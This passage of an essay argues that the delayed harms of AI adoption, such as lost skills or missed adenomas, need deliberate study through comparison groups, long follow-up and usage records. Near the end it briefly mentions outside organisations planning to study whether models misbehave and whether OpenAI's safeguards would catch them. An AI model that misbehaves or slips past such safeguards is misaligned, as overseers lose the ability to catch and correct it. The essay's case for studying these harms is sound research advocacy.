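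The technology also changes faster than a late harm can appear. If a new model replaced the old one every six months, a ten-year study would span 20 models. There are also few separate groups to compare, because a few developers sell to nearly the whole world. The same is true of AI agents that run on the same few models.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern culture has lost the ability to correct itself. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single elite world culture. He says that because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die, so there is little selection among the few that remain. Their surroundings also change quickly, and activists push for changes that have little to do with a culture's survival. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains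 his premise that competition between cultures does more to keep them adapted than changes within them do. Hanson takes falling birth rates as a sign that the world's main culture is becoming less adaptive.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that competition between cultures could hardly have produced the many steps of cassava processing in a reasonable time, so change within cultures must matter more. Another blamed the speed of change, and thought that some people can reason fairly well about long-term effects even if few others listen to them. Someone replying agreed that change had sped up, but said that three other conditions for cultural evolution had got worse too. In a separate comment on the site, someone questioned the word "drift" because the changes seem to have a direction. The commenter suggested that if people or groups are gaining at the expense of the larger society,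 enforcement could restrain them without any culture having to die.

The cassava objection is a good one for slow harms. The New Guinea figures suggest that competition between groups was too slow to give much protection against them, so societies have probably lost little of that protection. Hanson's point about variety is harder to answer, because researchers who deliberately compare groups also need groups that differ.

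### Looking for harm on purpose

Modern societies need not wait for careless users to fail. Custom had not stopped kuru or pellagra, but investigators worked out their causes. With AI, investigators can begin before most of the damage is done. The colonoscopy researchers counted adenomas, which a doctor can find the same day but which usually take years to become cancer, if they ever do. In effect, this gave them an immediate cue for a late harm, so they did not have to wait for extra cases of cancer. The maths trial detected a loss that the students had not noticed, and tested a remedy at the same time.

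Once somebody has found a better practice, imitation can spread it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy was to accept losses at the start for larger gains later. Only one of 600 players in all-human populations discovered it. In another 15 populations, the first of five generations included three computer programs that had learned the strategy by practice. People could see how well earlier players had scored overall, and most copied the programs. In nine of the 15 populations, at least some players used the strategy in every later generation, though the programs were no longer taking part. This suggests that people will copy a precaution that brings losses at first if someone shows them its full result, though a game of only ten moves isn't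 evidence about delays of years.

This argument strongly supports deliberate inquiry over blind selection, but it gives less reason to expect that inquiry will happen in time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules later. People can learn from a break-in within days, but they can learn from a slow harm only if someone arranges to gather the evidence.

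Researchers need comparison groups, which disappear once everyone has adopted AI. Detecting a drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent by the usual standard takes about 820 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same doctor have similar results. Hospitals could adopt a system in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group, much as the boll weevil reached different counties at different times. Such comparisons are much harder for a loss of variety or political influence, because researchers would have to compare whole communities or countries.

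They also need long follow-up. The colonoscopy data ended in March 2022, but the paper appeared in August 2025, and hospitals could have been using a different system by then. Studies of a habit, such as letting AI write every first draft, would stay relevant longer than studies of one product.

Records of use matter because people don't remember well which tools they used and when. OpenAI could reconstruct the break-in from stored actions and messages, and banks now need to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it. A study of lost skill would need similar records for ordinary users, linked to their later results at work or school. Developers hold most of the data. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), even OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people rely partly on a measure of how well its models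 predict text, and outsiders cannot verify the company's figures.

Finally, somebody has to pay people to look for delayed harms. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the access was much narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations plan to study whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. None of the planned work involves following users for years. Amodei wants a law that makes companies report serious incidents, but if a doctor misses a few more adenomas each year, there is no incident to report.
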